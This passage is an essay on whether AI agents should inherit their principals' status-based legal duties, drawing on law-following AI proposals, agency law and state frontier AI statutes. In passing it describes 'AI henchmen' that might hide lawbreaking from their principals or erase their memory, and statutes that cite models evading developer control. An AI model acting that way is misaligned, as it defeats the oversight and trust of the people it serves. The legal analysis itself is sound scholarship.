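# Should an AI agent inherit the legal duties of the person it acts for?

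## Legal duties that depend on who you are

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email, querying a database, filing forms or placing orders, to carry out a task someone gave it. The person or organization it acts for is its principal, a term already used in law and economics. Human agents, such as purchasing clerks, estate agents, company directors and police officers, have the legal duties that bind everyone and often further duties that come with their jobs. An AI agent has neither, because the law currently places duties only on persons. Someone who wants an AI agent to obey the law must therefore decide which laws it should follow. The hard part is deciding whether it should follow those that bind its principal because of who the principal is. For example, a hospital must keep its patients' records confidential, and its AI agent could either treat that duty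 as its own or obey only the law that binds everyone.

Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as an agent. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) loosely describe agents as systems that plan and adapt on their own and act directly in virtual or real settings. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, but they concede that legislation would need a lower threshold. The choice of definition matters little here, since even a system that can only send emails can breach a confidence.

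O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for an AI agent designed to refuse illegal actions, even when its principal orders them or they offer a shortcut to a lawful goal. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal to its principal but weighs legal consequences like any other drawback. They compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic rules only because a traffic stop would endanger his business, and who would have no reason to obey them where nobody could catch him.

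Their proposal does not cover every law. They prioritize the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) over more specialized fields. They allow that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk, and they think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. In a shorter essay, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, two of them (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) expect that obeying literally every law would be impracticable and too burdensome, and they list "which laws?" among the open questions.

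### General duties and status duties

Part of that open question depends on the agent's position. A general duty is a legal duty that binds everyone, such as the duty not to steal or defraud. A status duty binds only people with a certain position, relationship or licence, such as employers, hospitals, officials and company insiders. Writers on AI agents rarely use these terms, but their examples reflect the distinction. In their research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues say it matters far more that agents refrain from murder and follow the Constitution than that they refrain from jaywalking. They say agents must follow the Constitution "if acting under color of law", meaning with the authority of the state, but they attach no such condition to the duty not to murder. The laws they consider most important therefore already include a status duty.

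Four cases will recur. Each simplifies US law, and in each the trouble comes from a status duty.

- A hospital uses an AI agent to manage its records and correspondence. A manager tells it to send a list of patients, with their diagnoses, to a marketing firm. The hospital owes those patients confidentiality, and a passer-by who happened to learn the same names would not owe them the same duty.
- A police department uses an AI agent to sort digital evidence. A detective tells it to read the private messages on a suspect's phone, which officers took during the arrest, although no judge has issued a warrant. The Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's limit on searches and seizures, restrains the government and those who act for it, and leaves private people to other laws.
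- An employer uses an AI agent to rank job applicants, and the agent marks down anyone who left university before a certain year. Graduation year is a stand-in for age. The ban on age discrimination in hiring falls on employers, and someone who merely prefers younger tennis partners does not violate it.
- A listed company uses an AI agent to manage its investments. Two days before the company publishes its earnings, the finance director gives the agent the figures and tells it to trade in the company's shares. Insiders may not trade on such knowledge, while an outsider who had worked out the same figures from public data could.

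None of the four instructions calls for theft, fraud or violence, so an agent that obeyed only general duties could carry out all four as written. In a real case, an agent could easily breach a general duty as well. The hospital's agent might lie to a patient to complete its list, or the police agent might break into an online account.

### Attributing acts and imputing duties

Whether an agent inherits its principal's duties is a different question from whether the principal answers for what its agent does. Imputing duties means treating what binds the principal as binding the agent. Attributing acts works in the opposite direction, by treating what the agent did as done by the principal. People often answer the first question with the rule for the second, partly because both use the vocabulary of agency.

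| | Attributing acts | Imputing duties |
|---|---|---|
| What passes | An act and its legal consequences | A duty |
| Direction | From agent to principal | From principal to agent |
| In the hospital case | Does the law treat the hospital as having sent the list? | Should the AI agent itself refuse to send the list? |
| When it matters most | After the act, when a court decides who answers for it | Before the act, when a developer decides how the agent should behave |

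*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out how traditional agency law attributes an agent's acts to a principal. The principal may give the agent actual authority, expressly or by implication. The principal may also create ostensible authority, through words or conduct that lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has the power to act. In narrow circumstances, such as an emergency, agency can arise without the principal's consent. Principals who want to avoid the consequences of an agent's acts usually argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. Agents often rely on implied authority, because nobody can write complete instructions. As *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, implied authority covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require.

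These rules determine when an agent's act counts as the principal's, but they do not by themselves transfer the principal's duties to the agent. For example, a purchasing clerk's signature can commit a company to pay for a thousand chairs, but signing does not make the clerk owe the company's taxes.

The gap matters because attributing the agent's acts to the hospital may be enough for some purposes but not for others. If the hospital's agent sends the list, a court can find that the hospital broke its duty of confidentiality without supposing that the agent had any such duty. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates questions of an AI system's legal status from questions of attribution and governance, and argues that attribution through agency achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood. That may well be right for a patient who wants compensation, although respondeat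 superior, the rule that makes employers liable for employees' torts, first requires a tort by the employee. But it doesn't settle what the developer should have the agent do when the manager instructs it to send the list. The hospital's liability could give a loyal agent a reason to refuse, but only to protect the hospital, and that reason weakens as the chance of discovery falls.

Imputing the duty to the agent would not relieve the hospital of responsibility. Some critics fear that talk of AI duties will shield developers and users, but O'Keefe and colleagues would require both to make sure that the AI follows the law. They think such talk describes more accurately what developers and users are doing, which is creating and directing a new kind of actor.

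### Why an AI agent has no legal duties today

US law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. This problem arises before any choice between general and status duties. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare demanding that AI follow the law today to demanding that cows or rocks follow it, because no law applies to them. An agent cannot refuse illegal actions until something makes its actions legal or illegal. O'Keefe calls this the Law-Grounding Problem in a later post, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025).

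*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) recounts that O'Keefe and colleagues start from orthodox agency doctrine, which developed on the assumption that agents keep an independent obligation to follow the law. Human agents, such as clerks, already have general legal duties, so agency law never had to supply them. It therefore offers no ready-made set for an AI agent that has none of its own.

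Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents' behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal classification, and that in this sense they become de facto subjects of law. In Kolt's example, a start-up founder hands market research, product design and the investor pitch to three AI agents. One scrapes websites, perhaps against their terms of service, another takes ideas from patent databases, and the third writes glowing forecasts that may amount to misrepresentation. The argument works well for misrepresentation, where the standard hardly depends on who is speaking. It helps less with the marketing list, because whether sending the list complies with the law depends on the sender's legal position, and the agent doesn't have one yet.

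O'Keefe's post sets out two remedies. Under the Actual Approach, the law would impose actual duties on AI agents, and "that AI violated the Sherman Act" (the main US antitrust statute) could be true in the same way as "Jane Doe violated the Sherman Act." Under the Fictive Approach, the sentence about the AI would be shorthand for saying that the AI did something that would have violated the Act if a human had done it. Judging each act this way is the human-equivalent test.

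The Actual Approach rests on the idea of a legal actor, a term that O'Keefe and colleagues coined for an entity that the law recognizes as capable of actions of its own and on which it imposes duties. A legal actor need not have rights, whereas a legal person has both rights and duties. They support this separation by pointing to children and comatose patients, who have protected interests but fewer duties than competent adults because they are less able, or wholly unable, to reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour. If lawmakers can protect those who cannot follow legal reasons, they can also bind something that follows legal reasons and has no protected interests. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical example of humans with duties and no rights is slavery, and they reject it as a model.

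O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that an AI system is a tool, and that when someone is stabbed we blame the stabber, not the knife. They accept this for ordinary knives, but think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be perfectly reasonable to require it to do so. This argument depends on what an AI agent can do, so it does not require the agent to be conscious. It does require the agent to recognize its duties with some reliability. That is harder for duties that depend on status than for general ones, because the agent must know whom it works for and in what capacity.

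Another objection is that many legal wrongs require intent or knowledge, and some scholars deny that AI systems have either. The proposal includes several possible solutions. A court could treat information that someone gave the agent as information it knows, read the agent's written reasoning as evidence of purpose, or draw on research into the inner workings of models. Lawmakers could also prohibit the act itself, regardless of intent or knowledge. In the share-trading case, the first and simplest method would be enough, because the finance director put the unpublished figures into the agent's instructions. The proposal does not specify which method to use, so this part of it is unfinished.

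The Fictive Approach avoids most of this work. O'Keefe grants that it requires no new legal category and that it matches how people already talk when they say a chatbot infringed a copyright. Lawyers also reason this way about immunity. Even if the King of England cannot be prosecuted, they can ask whether his acts would be lawful if he had no immunity. O'Keefe still prefers actual duties, at least in some cases. His strongest reason is that AI agents may soon act in ways no human could, such as copying themselves, talking with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did such things would have broken the law. The Fictive Approach also cannot handle a law written only for AI agents, since no human could violate it. Actual duties would also supply the underlying tort that respondeat superior requires.

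These are good reasons, but the status cases go wrong even without strange future agents. A hospital clerk could email the patient list in under a minute, so an agent that does the same is easy to compare to a human. But the comparison doesn't settle the agent's duties until someone specifies which human.

### Which human?

In the police case, the agent reads the messages on the seized phone without a warrant. To apply the human-equivalent test, the designer has to imagine a human doing the same thing, and there are at least three candidates for who that human is.

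One is a stranger who has ended up with the phone and has no connection to the police. The Fourth Amendment then doesn't apply, though other laws might, depending on how the stranger got the phone and whether he forced a lock. But a stranger cannot obtain a search warrant, so the test gives the same result whether or not a judge has approved the search. That makes it useless as a guide to police work, because it could allow a search that lacked a required warrant or forbid one that had it.

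A better candidate is a human agent in the same job, such as a detective or a forensic examiner in the department. By that standard, the AI agent may read the messages that a warrant covers. If there is no warrant and no recognized exception applies, it should refuse, because reading the messages would be an unconstitutional search.

The remaining candidate is the principal, the department itself. The answer to this instruction stays the same, because the Amendment restrains the department as well as its officers. But the department may also have duties that an individual detective does not personally owe, such as answering public records requests, keeping to its contracts with suppliers and providing a safe workplace. An agent modelled on the department would have to consider any of these duties that were relevant to its task.

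In the employer case, unlike the police case, the verdict on the AI agent can depend on whether we compare it with the human doing the job or with the organization. If the statute bans only the employer from discriminating by age, a human recruiter who marks down applicants who graduated long ago breaches no duty of her own, although the law attributes her act to the employer, which is in breach. An AI agent that does the same has acted illegally if we compare it with the employer, but not if we compare it with the recruiter.

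This choice remains under the Actual Approach. Making an AI agent a legal actor lets it owe duties, but does not make it a hospital, an employer or an officer. A legislature could require an AI agent that handles records for a hospital to keep them confidential. Without such a law, a court would have to reason from a human or organization that already owes the duty.

Existing legal texts that compare an AI's conduct to a human's mostly don't specify who the human is. Kolt notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to risks from model conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if "committed by a human". Those laws don't need to specify which human, because all four are breaches of duties that everyone has. O'Keefe and colleagues report that a 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers of certain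 models strictly liable for certain harms when a model's conduct would satisfy the elements of negligence, or of any intentional tort or crime, "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". That phrase specifies the human's age and sanity but not their job. Read literally, it describes someone with no job-specific duties, though a court might treat the job as part of the conduct.

O'Keefe and his co-authors lean towards comparing an AI agent with a human agent in the same job. They write that if the law imposed no duties on AI agents, an AI agent would owe less than "a human agent in an analogous situation", which they call manifestly unjust. The shorter essay by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan uses the phrase "similarly situated humans". Neither text uses its phrase to settle a dispute about status duties, so neither phrase should be read as a worked-out position on them. O'Keefe's own definition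 of the Fictive Approach, written a few months after the essay, mentions only "a human".

Similar wording appears in European guidance. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that may cause systemic risk, and defined it partly by the legal duties that would fall on "similarly situated persons". The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), keeps the definition, under which a model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard to those duties or to the legally protected interests of the people its actions affect. The entry has modest practical force because it is part of a list of possible risk sources for developers to consider and places no duty on any model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also points out that the Code is voluntary.

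The phrase "similarly situated" fairly clearly excludes a stranger, since someone with no tie to the hospital is not in the same position as the hospital's agent. "Persons" can include organizations as well as humans, and the Code's glossary elsewhere uses the phrase "a natural or legal person". A reader could therefore take the similarly situated person to be either the hospital's records clerk or the hospital itself. The clause about protected interests helps by directing attention to the patient, but only some people are bound to keep a patient's information secret, so the reader still has to decide whose position the agent shares.

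On the separate-helper view, an AI agent should obey only general duties, as a stranger hired to help would. On the extension view, it should be bound by every duty of the principal that bears on the task, so the comparison is to the principal. On the delegated-function view, the only status duties it should take on are those attached to the work it is given. This view usually gives the same result as comparing the agent to a human in the same job, but not always. The ban on age discrimination attaches to the work of hiring, so an AI agent that ranks applicants would be bound by it even where the human recruiter is not personally bound by it.

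## The case for binding the agent by its principal's duties

The hospital's manager could ask either a human clerk or the AI agent to send the patient list. A clerk who works with medical records has usually learned that they are confidential, and might well refuse. An AI agent that obeys only general duties would send the list. The patients' protection then depends on which one the manager chose, and the patients have no say in that choice.

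The extension view avoids this result because the hospital's duty would bind the agent too. Nobody seems to defend the view under that name. Its best defence combines premises from several writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

### Shedding a duty by delegating the work

The main argument is that an organization could otherwise evade its duties by handing work to software. A status duty protects somebody, as confidentiality protects patients, and an organization can keep such a duty only through whoever does the work. If the work passes from people who observe the duty to software that does not, the patients lose their protection even though no legislature has repealed it. Organizations should not be able to strip other people of protection this way, so the duty must apply to whoever or whatever performs the task.

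Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, describes agency law as letting principals act through others while ensuring that they do not thereby escape liability or the other consequences of their choices. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, apply a similar idea to AI, holding that people should not, in general, get a reduced duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. One of their examples is the fiduciary, such as a trustee, whom the law holds to the highest standard of care for a client's interests. A company that gives fiduciary work to an AI program must still meet that standard. Because a fiduciary's duty comes from its status, their principle covers more than the ordinary care that everyone owes.

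Wein (1992) had already argued much the same about vending machines, parking gates and cash machines in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*. Wein wrote that when a machine adequately replaces a person, the customer's legal relationship with it should mirror the one the customer used to have with the human agent.

Wein also collected cases in which automation reduced a duty. In *Ellish v. Airport Parking Co. of America* (1973), a New York case, a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to an airport car park and later returned to find her car gone. The thief had apparently taken another ticket from the same machine and used it to drive her car out past the attendant. Courts have often treated parking in a staffed car park as a bailment, which obliges whoever holds another person's property to look after it. The majority held that in an automated car park the loss fell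 on the customer. A ticket machine was therefore enough to remove a status duty, one that comes from holding someone else's property. The dissenting judge thought it would be ironic if a cost-saving device reduced the operator's responsibility.

Other examples are less troubling. In 1978 the president of a Connecticut bank complained that his competitors' cash machines served customers on Sundays, when state law forbade him to open. A New York court had held in 1960 that a coin-operated laundry could run on Sundays if neither the owner nor any employee was there. If Sunday closing laws exist to give clerks a day off, a machine that works on Sunday doesn't harm the people they protect, but it does if the laws exist to keep the Sabbath quiet. The evasion argument therefore works only where the switch to a machine harms the person the law protects, as it did when the driver lost her car.

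Some courts have refused to let people avoid a legal duty by using a machine. Wisconsin once let sellers supply condoms only to married people, and only to prevent disease. A vending machine could not check either condition. In *State v. Arnold* (1935), the court declined to set a lower standard for machines than for human sellers, and it held the machine's proprietor criminally liable.

### The principal still owes the duty

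*Arnold* also shows the main weakness of the evasion argument. The court could punish the proprietor because he still had his duty after switching to a machine. The hospital likewise still has its duty if its AI agent sends the list. Ayres and Balkin say that AI programs are not the responsible actors, and that the duties fall on the people and companies that use them. Their principle prevents the hospital from blaming its software, but does not by itself require the software to refuse.

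The argument therefore also depends on the claim that liability after the event deters too little. O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to think so. An AI henchman has no selfish motive to betray its principal to the police, for example in exchange for a plea bargain. Its memory may be erasable. It might even hide its lawbreaking from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. Each of these makes discovery less likely and so reduces the penalty a principal can expect. Where the principal is a government, immunity can reduce it further. Some harms are also hard to undo. If the marketing firm's staff learn a diagnosis, a court cannot make them forget it. How well liability deters in practice is an empirical question, and it probably differs between a large hospital with a compliance office and a small employer that nobody audits.

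Another reason for wanting the agent to refuse, independent of deterrence, is that some duties consist largely of turning people away. Wein imagines a coin-operated machine that sells guns. Society relies on human gun dealers to sell only to sane adults without criminal records, but the machine would sell to anyone with the money. A dealer could not keep this duty through such a machine, however heavy the penalty. Similarly, a hospital keeps its duty of confidentiality by rejecting improper requests one at a time. If only the AI agent reads the requests, only the agent can reject the improper ones.

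Ayres and Balkin reach nearly the same conclusion by starting from the principal's duties. They say that a company using AI for fiduciary work must "train, regulate, and maintain the program accordingly". By that reasoning, the hospital's own duty could require it to use an agent that keeps confidences, even if the agent has no legal duties. For a developer, the result would be much the same in practice as under the extension view. But the hospital could also meet its duty by having a privacy officer approve every disclosure. The gun-machine argument shows that there must be a refusal somewhere in the process. It supports putting that refusal in the agent only where human review is too slow or too expensive, which is often why an organization wanted an agent.

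Giving the agent a duty of its own also risks letting its principal escape liability. Wein thought that an intelligent machine might sometimes count as an independent contractor, meaning someone who works for a hirer without being an employee. A hirer is often not liable for a contractor's wrongs, and Wein accepted that this classification could shield a machine's owner. The law has exceptions, including when a statute places the duty on the hirer or courts have declared the duty non-delegable. A legislature that imputed the hospital's duty to its agent would be wise to add that the hospital still owes it, so that the hospital could not use the rule to evade the duty.

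### As good as which human?

The evasion argument has another gap. Ayres and Balkin, like Wein, compare the AI agent with the human agent it replaces. O'Keefe and colleagues, who cite both, also use a human agent as the standard. None of them compares the AI agent with its principal.

In the employer case, the human recruiter may have no personal duty under the ban on age discrimination. If so, replacing her with an AI agent removes no legal duty from whoever ranks the applicants, and the employer remains liable as before. A rule of parity with the human agent would then give the AI agent no duty under the ban, while the extension view would give it the employer's duty.

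A defender of the extension view can reply that recruiters' own motives helped protect applicants in practice. A recruiter might object to marking down older applicants because she thinks it wrong, cares about her reputation, or might one day have to testify about it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people obey the law partly from fear of consequences and partly from respect for the law. An AI agent designed only for loyalty has neither that respect nor a career to lose. Replacing the recruiter with such an agent can therefore leave older applicants less protected, even though no legal duty has disappeared. Requiring the agent to observe the employer's duty would restore that protection.

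This is the most persuasive version of the evasion argument because it explains why an AI agent might need a duty that a human in the same job does not. But it assumes that human recruiters often object. If a recruiter would have followed the instruction, an agent that refuses gives applicants more protection than they had before. That may be good, but it is a reform, and its defenders have to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

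### An agent with no affairs of its own

A second argument is that an AI agent lacks independence, since it has no business, conscience or reputation of its own to weigh against its principal's duties. A human clerk has a life and interests apart from her employer's, so it would be harsh to expose her to every penalty the employer faces.

The law sometimes punishes a person only for what she knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin think the best justification for this is liberty, since a stricter standard would frighten people out of innocent and even valuable acts. Current programs have no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin defend objective standards for AI. They don't argue for wider duties, but their reasoning also applies to wider duties, because an additional duty takes no freedom from the agent. An additional duty can still harm other people. For example, a hospital agent that applies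 confidentiality rules too strictly might withhold a patient's allergies from an emergency doctor.

Agency law gives the lack of independence a more formal basis. Comment e to section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrumentality of the person who uses it. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person can be a principal or an agent in law, and a program is not a person, so it is comparable to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic", or a venture of their own. DeMott says that a malfunctioning program is not analogous to such an employee, even if it behaves in ways nobody anticipated. On this account, the hospital itself sent the list, and no second actor was involved who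 might have had fewer duties.

But this supports attributing the act to the hospital, not imputing the hospital's duty to the agent. If a company types a libellous letter, the company is responsible, but its typewriter has no duty to prevent the libel. Instruments have no duties, so being an instrument cannot be the reason an AI agent has its principal's duties. The knife that could retract its blade was different because of what it could perceive and do. The better an AI agent becomes at recognizing and refusing a breach, the less it resembles a typewriter. Powell reads the *Restatement* as DeMott does but expects autonomous systems to test its account of who or what can be a person. *Machines Without Principals* likewise accepts that existing machines are agents or instruments of legal persons, but suggests that fully autonomous ones may be quite different.

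Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, offer a better link between being software and having duties. They think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to AI agents, because the agents are fundamentally software. They instead treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers satisfy through design rather than through the incentives and penalties used to manage human agents. Someone who regards the agent as a mere tool might therefore still want legal duties built into it. However, the duties that Desai and Riedl find missing from current computer science are loyalty and the avoidance of conflicts of interest, which an agent owes to its principal. An agent could be perfectly loyal to the hospital's management and still send the list, so the extension view would have to add the duties that the hospital owes to outsiders.

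The law on an agent's authority gives more support to the extension view. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a legal encyclopedia under which an agent's authority generally covers what the principal may lawfully do, and excludes anything the principal could not do directly. The hospital may not give patients' diagnoses to a marketing firm, so its manager cannot authorize anyone else to do so on its behalf. Here the relevant limits are the principal's, not those of a human in the same job. It also doesn't matter that a passer-by could freely repeat the same names, because the agent is acting on the hospital's authority.

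This shows only that the instruction carries no authority and the agent need not obey it, not that an agent who obeys breaches a duty of its own. For a developer the difference may be small, since an agent designed to act only within its authority would decline anyway. Company law goes further for directors. As O'Keefe and colleagues recount, directors who intentionally cause their company to break the law breach their own duty of good faith, and they must also monitor for violations by others. So the law sometimes requires those who act for an organization to guard against breaches of its duties. But directors run the company and owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so extending the rule to a records clerk, or to the software that replaces one, is a big step.

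### The firm's mind and the firm's workforce

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed two ways to tie algorithms more closely to the companies that use them. His paper *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) explains the problem behind these proposals. The law has long defined corporate misconduct, from discrimination to insider trading, in terms of misconduct by employees, but when algorithms make the decisions, there may be no guilty employee. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis predicted that automation would increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability if the law did not change.

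Suppose instead that, in the share-trading case, the company's accounting system automatically passes the unpublished earnings to its investment agent, and the agent trades on them without any instruction from the finance director. The company has profited from inside knowledge, but no employee decided to use it.

Diamantis's first solution borrows the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking. A person's mind can thus include a calculator or a Rolodex. Diamantis applies this to corporations, whose minds would then include the algorithms they think with. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies the same idea to generative AI and proposes formal measures of what a corporation knows, to produce audit records that a court could use. If the investment agent is part of the company's mind, the company knew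 the figures and chose to trade. This is probably the closest the literature comes to the extension view, because the agent is no longer an outsider that could have different duties from the company.

The second solution is to treat the algorithm as an employee. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) calls an algorithm "employed" when a corporation has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if the algorithm were a human employee.

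Both solutions would make the company answer for its algorithm, but they suggest different duties for the AI agent. If the agent is part of the employer's mind, its decision to mark down an older applicant is the employer's own, so the natural standard for its conduct is the ban that applies to the employer. An agent that is more like an employee is naturally compared with the recruiter, who may have no personal duty under that ban. Of Diamantis's two solutions, the extended mind therefore gives the extension view better support.

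Even then, the support is indirect, because Diamantis wants to hold companies accountable and so argues from the algorithm's conduct to the company's liability. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, he adds that companies are in the best position to discipline and correct their employees, and that the same reasoning extends to their algorithms. That gives a company a reason to correct an agent that trades on inside knowledge. It could make the agent refuse, deny it access to the earnings, or have a person approve each trade. A company that found all of these too expensive might accept the risk of a fine, an option the extension view would remove.

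### What "every duty" can sensibly mean

The extension view binds an AI agent only by those of its principal's duties that bear on its task, because binding it by all of them would be absurd. Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper has an agent that sends out her invoices. She must also answer a jury summons and pay child support, but the agent cannot sit on a jury and has no child, and neither duty has anything to do with invoices.

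A workable test is whether the agent would put its principal in breach of a legal duty by doing what it was told. The result depends on the task as well as the duty. The bookkeeper's duty to pay child support doesn't affect how the agent handles invoicing, but it does matter if she gives the agent control of her bank account and tells it to cancel the court-ordered payments. The agent would then refuse because cancelling them would help her disobey the court, though it wouldn't take on her duty to support the child.

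The test also covers duties that come from another part of the principal's affairs. Suppose a former patient is suing the hospital, and the manager tells the records agent to delete old emails to save storage. A party to a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. The hospital has that duty because it is a defendant, not because it is a hospital or because the agent manages its records. Under the extension view, the agent should keep the emails if it knows about the lawsuit.

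Under the same test, the agent does not have to check that its principal meets every legal duty. A hospital must keep its fire exits clear and pay its payroll taxes, but a records agent breaches neither duty by filing correspondence. The evasion argument does not require the agent to look for blocked exits, because the hospital has not assigned it that work. The test is harder to apply to duties to take positive steps, since an agent can put its principal in breach by leaving part of its own task undone.

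A supporter of the extension view can also accept the limited set of priority laws that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, so "every duty" need not mean duties under every law. The view concerns whose duties count once someone has decided which laws the agent should follow. If data protection law is on the list, the agent observes it as it applies to the hospital, but if parking regulations are not, the hospital's duties under them do not bind the agent.

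Contractual duties are the hardest to fit into this case. A contract generally binds only those who made it, so a company that promises to buy all its chairs from one supplier has a duty that outsiders don't, and that duty clearly bears on its purchasing agent's work. But the usual remedy for breaking such a promise is compensation, and companies sometimes decide that a better deal is worth paying it. An agent that refused every breach of contract would take that decision away from its principal. The evasion argument is also much weaker here, because money can usually compensate a supplier for a lost order but often can't compensate a patient whose diagnosis has reached a marketing firm. For ordinary commercial contracts, it would make more sense for the agent to point out the breach and let its principal decide.

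## The case for binding the agent by general law only

On the separate-helper view, an AI agent does not take on the legal duties of the person or organization it acts for. A courier who carries a sealed envelope from a hospital to a marketing firm must not steal it, but he need not ask whether the patients named inside agreed to have their details sent, because that duty stays with the hospital. Likewise, a web designer who builds a company's careers page does not take on the company's duties as an employer.

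This fits a plausible account of why status duties exist. On that account, a hospital has them because patients have to tell it things they would tell almost nobody else, and because it can charge for its services, keep consent forms and employ lawyers who know the privacy rules. An agent sent on one errand may see only a list of names and an email address, and not the authorizations that every patient on the list signed last spring. If it refuses, it may block something lawful, whereas the manager can check the records before deciding.

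The courier comparison makes the view look stronger than it is, because a courier can't see inside the envelope. The hospital's agent compiles the list, reads the diagnoses and writes the covering email, so it is more like a temporary clerk. Most people would expect a clerk to ask about consent. A defender can reply that she asks because the hospital trained her to, and that the hospital can instruct its AI agent to ask too. But a manager who would rather not hear the question can leave that instruction out.

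### Few rules that everybody knows

The best argument for the separate-helper view is that the law that binds everyone has a short core, which forbids killing, injuring, stealing, defrauding, threatening and breaking into other people's homes or computers. These rules protect the interests people care about most, and people learn most of them as children. An agent that works for a hospital in the morning and a police department in the afternoon would follow the same core in both jobs, so its developer could test it once. The agent would also have fewer chances to mistake whom it was working for.

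Binding the agent by general law only also makes the choice of jurisdiction matter less. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) points out that someone has to determine which jurisdiction's law an AI system should follow. It could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the people it affects live, among others. Theft is a crime in all of these places, but whether a clinic may email a diagnosis to a contractor is much more likely to depend on which one the agent picks.

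O'Keefe and colleagues raise two worries about interpretation that also favour settled rules. First, an agent relying on its own legal judgement might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They consider having agents predict what a court would decide instead, but many rules that bind the executive branch rarely come before a court. Second, if one district judge could change how every law-following agent read the law, that judge's mistakes would spread much further than they do now. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first. Both dangers are smaller in theft law, where courts have decided many cases, than in a specialized field with a handful of rulings.

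Agents bound by only a short list of laws might also be easier to sell. O'Keefe and colleagues describe every built-in legal constraint as a tax on the principal's goals, and they expect some customers to choose AI henchmen, which would break the law for their principals, if they are on the market. A business that would never commit extortion loses nothing by using an agent that refuses to help with it, but it might switch products if the agent kept stopping work over employment or record-keeping rules. Those extra constraints would protect nobody if customers switched to henchmen, though how many would do so is a guess.

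These arguments support a short list of important, settled rules, which differs somewhat from a list of general duties. Some general duties matter little, such as the rules against jaywalking, and some important rules are not general, such as the Fourth Amendment, which restrains only the state. Even the short list includes one vague rule, the duty to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends on the work.

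For the same reason, O'Keefe and colleagues only partly support this position. They doubt that an agent should obey every law, and they cite a book by Neil Gorsuch and Janie Nitze which argues that there is too much law. But constitutional law is among their priorities, so an agent that followed their ranking would be bound by the Fourth Amendment when it worked for the police, while one that followed the separate-helper view would not.

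### The crimes in the California and New York statutes

Legislators in two states have had to specify which kinds of AI conduct worry them most. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

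The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list in nearly the same words. It replaced a 2025 version that set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

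Earlier bills covered more than these four crimes, which anyone can commit. O'Keefe and colleagues note that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE bill as first introduced both covered any conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. That wording could have included crimes that only officials or company insiders can commit. A supporter of the separate-helper view can fairly point out that both states ended up with a short list of general crimes.

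The inference is weak, however, because these statutes address disasters. Age discrimination would almost never injure fifty people, so leaving discrimination off the list tells us little about whether an AI agent should avoid it. The duties in both statutes also fall on developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and not on the models. Under New York's statute, these duties apply in addition to those under other laws. One item on the list, "evading control," is not a general prohibition, because it depends on whose model it is, whereas a human employee commits no crime by walking out on her employer.

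Kolt and colleagues find some support in the two acts for designing AI systems to obey the rules that would apply to human actors. They say a system used in medical diagnosis should meet the appropriate standards of care and the requirements of informed consent and anti-discrimination law. They call this kind of alignment a lower bound on good behaviour, so even their minimum goes beyond general duties to include those that come with medical work.

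### Helping with somebody else's crime

General law includes a duty not to help other people commit crimes. This duty greatly changes the earlier impression that an agent bound only by general law could carry out all four test instructions.

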